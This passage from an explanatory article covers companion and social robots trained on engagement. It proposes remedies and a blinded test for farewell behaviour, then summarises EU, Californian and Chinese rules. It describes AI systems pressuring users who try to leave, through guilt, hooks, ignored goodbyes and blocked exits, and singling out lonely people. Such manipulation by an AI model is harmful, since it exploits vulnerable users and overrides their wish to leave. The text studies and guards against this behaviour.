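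Forbidding a robot to plead with people to stay protects them directly, whatever reward the robot learned from. *Responsible Personalisation* recommends restricting emotional appeals unless users or other key people have explicitly allowed them. A general filter on a language model would miss some of these appeals, as the filters in the chatbot experiments did. It is easier to switch the robot to a short list of approved replies once it detects a goodbye, such as "Goodbye", "See you next time" or a reminder about a forgotten umbrella. Designers can check every reply on the list, but they also have to stop the robot from moving closer or blocking the way.

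Limiting what the robot may learn about loneliness makes targeting harder, as the original goodbye example showed. But deleting a field called "lonely" isn't enough, because a system can infer things people never disclosed by combining harmless observations across many sessions, as *Responsible Personalisation* points out. A robot might identify a lonely person by noticing their evening visits and hearing no other voices.

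The paper's example is a robot that gives cognitive exercises to older adults. It stores only what it needs for the task and lets users delete their history. This design suits exercises better than companionship, because a companion robot has to notice that someone is lonely before it can suggest ringing a friend. One compromise is to let the robot use signs of loneliness during a conversation but keep them out of the data used to train the policy.

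### Testing the robot's farewells

Designers can check whether these remedies work by comparing the robot's replies to goodbyes before and after training. They save a copy of the language model before training it on engagement, then give both versions the same instructions and conversations, each ending in a goodbye. People who don't know which version wrote a reply judge whether it pressures the person to stay, using categories such as guilt, hooks and ignoring the goodbye.

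If training raises the share of replies that apply pressure from 5% to 10%, the test needs about 430 replies from each version, before and after training, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 200 replies from each version, the number collected from each companion app in the audit described earlier, the team would have that chance only if the share rose to about 13%.

An average can also hide targeting. If 2% of the simulated users seem lonely, only about nine of 430 goodbyes will come from them. The team should therefore test several hundred goodbyes from lonely users separately. It should also vary how clearly users say goodbye, how long they have been talking and whether they are repeating themselves.

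A third version, trained for just as long on a reward without engagement, would show whether any change came from the engagement signal or just from more training. The team also needs new test conversations after each round of changes, because repeatedly adjusting the robot to the same goodbyes may improve only its responses to those.

For a physical robot, the team also has to record movement. The team could have an actor turn to leave, then measure how soon the robot stops talking, whether it moves closer and whether it leaves a clear path. These scripted tests let the team find the worst behaviour first without exposing children or lonely people to it. They don't show how people feel about the robot's behaviour, so adults who are free to walk out should try the robot afterwards.

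### What the law requires

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. A museum robot that kept a visitor five minutes longer than they wanted probably wouldn't cause enough harm to be banned, but a companion robot that cut somebody off from their family might.

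The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. This could protect children and people with dementia. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a lonely but otherwise healthy adult might have to rely on the first ban. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, also limits what robots may collect. According to *Responsible Personalisation*, the GDPR's requirements on consent, transparency, data minimisation and purpose limitation apply directly to social robots that process personal data.

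California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The definition of a companion chatbot is probably broad enough to include a robot that keeps up a relationship through conversation. But the law doesn't prohibit operators from training a chatbot on engagement or letting it resist a user's goodbye. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more use, but legislators removed this.

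Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 come closer to protecting the wish to leave. They cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. Providers may not make dependence a design goal, and must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companions must offer an easy way out and stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button or saying a keyword. The final wording may differ from the draft, and a robot that stops only at a keyword could still fail to respond to someone edging towards the door.
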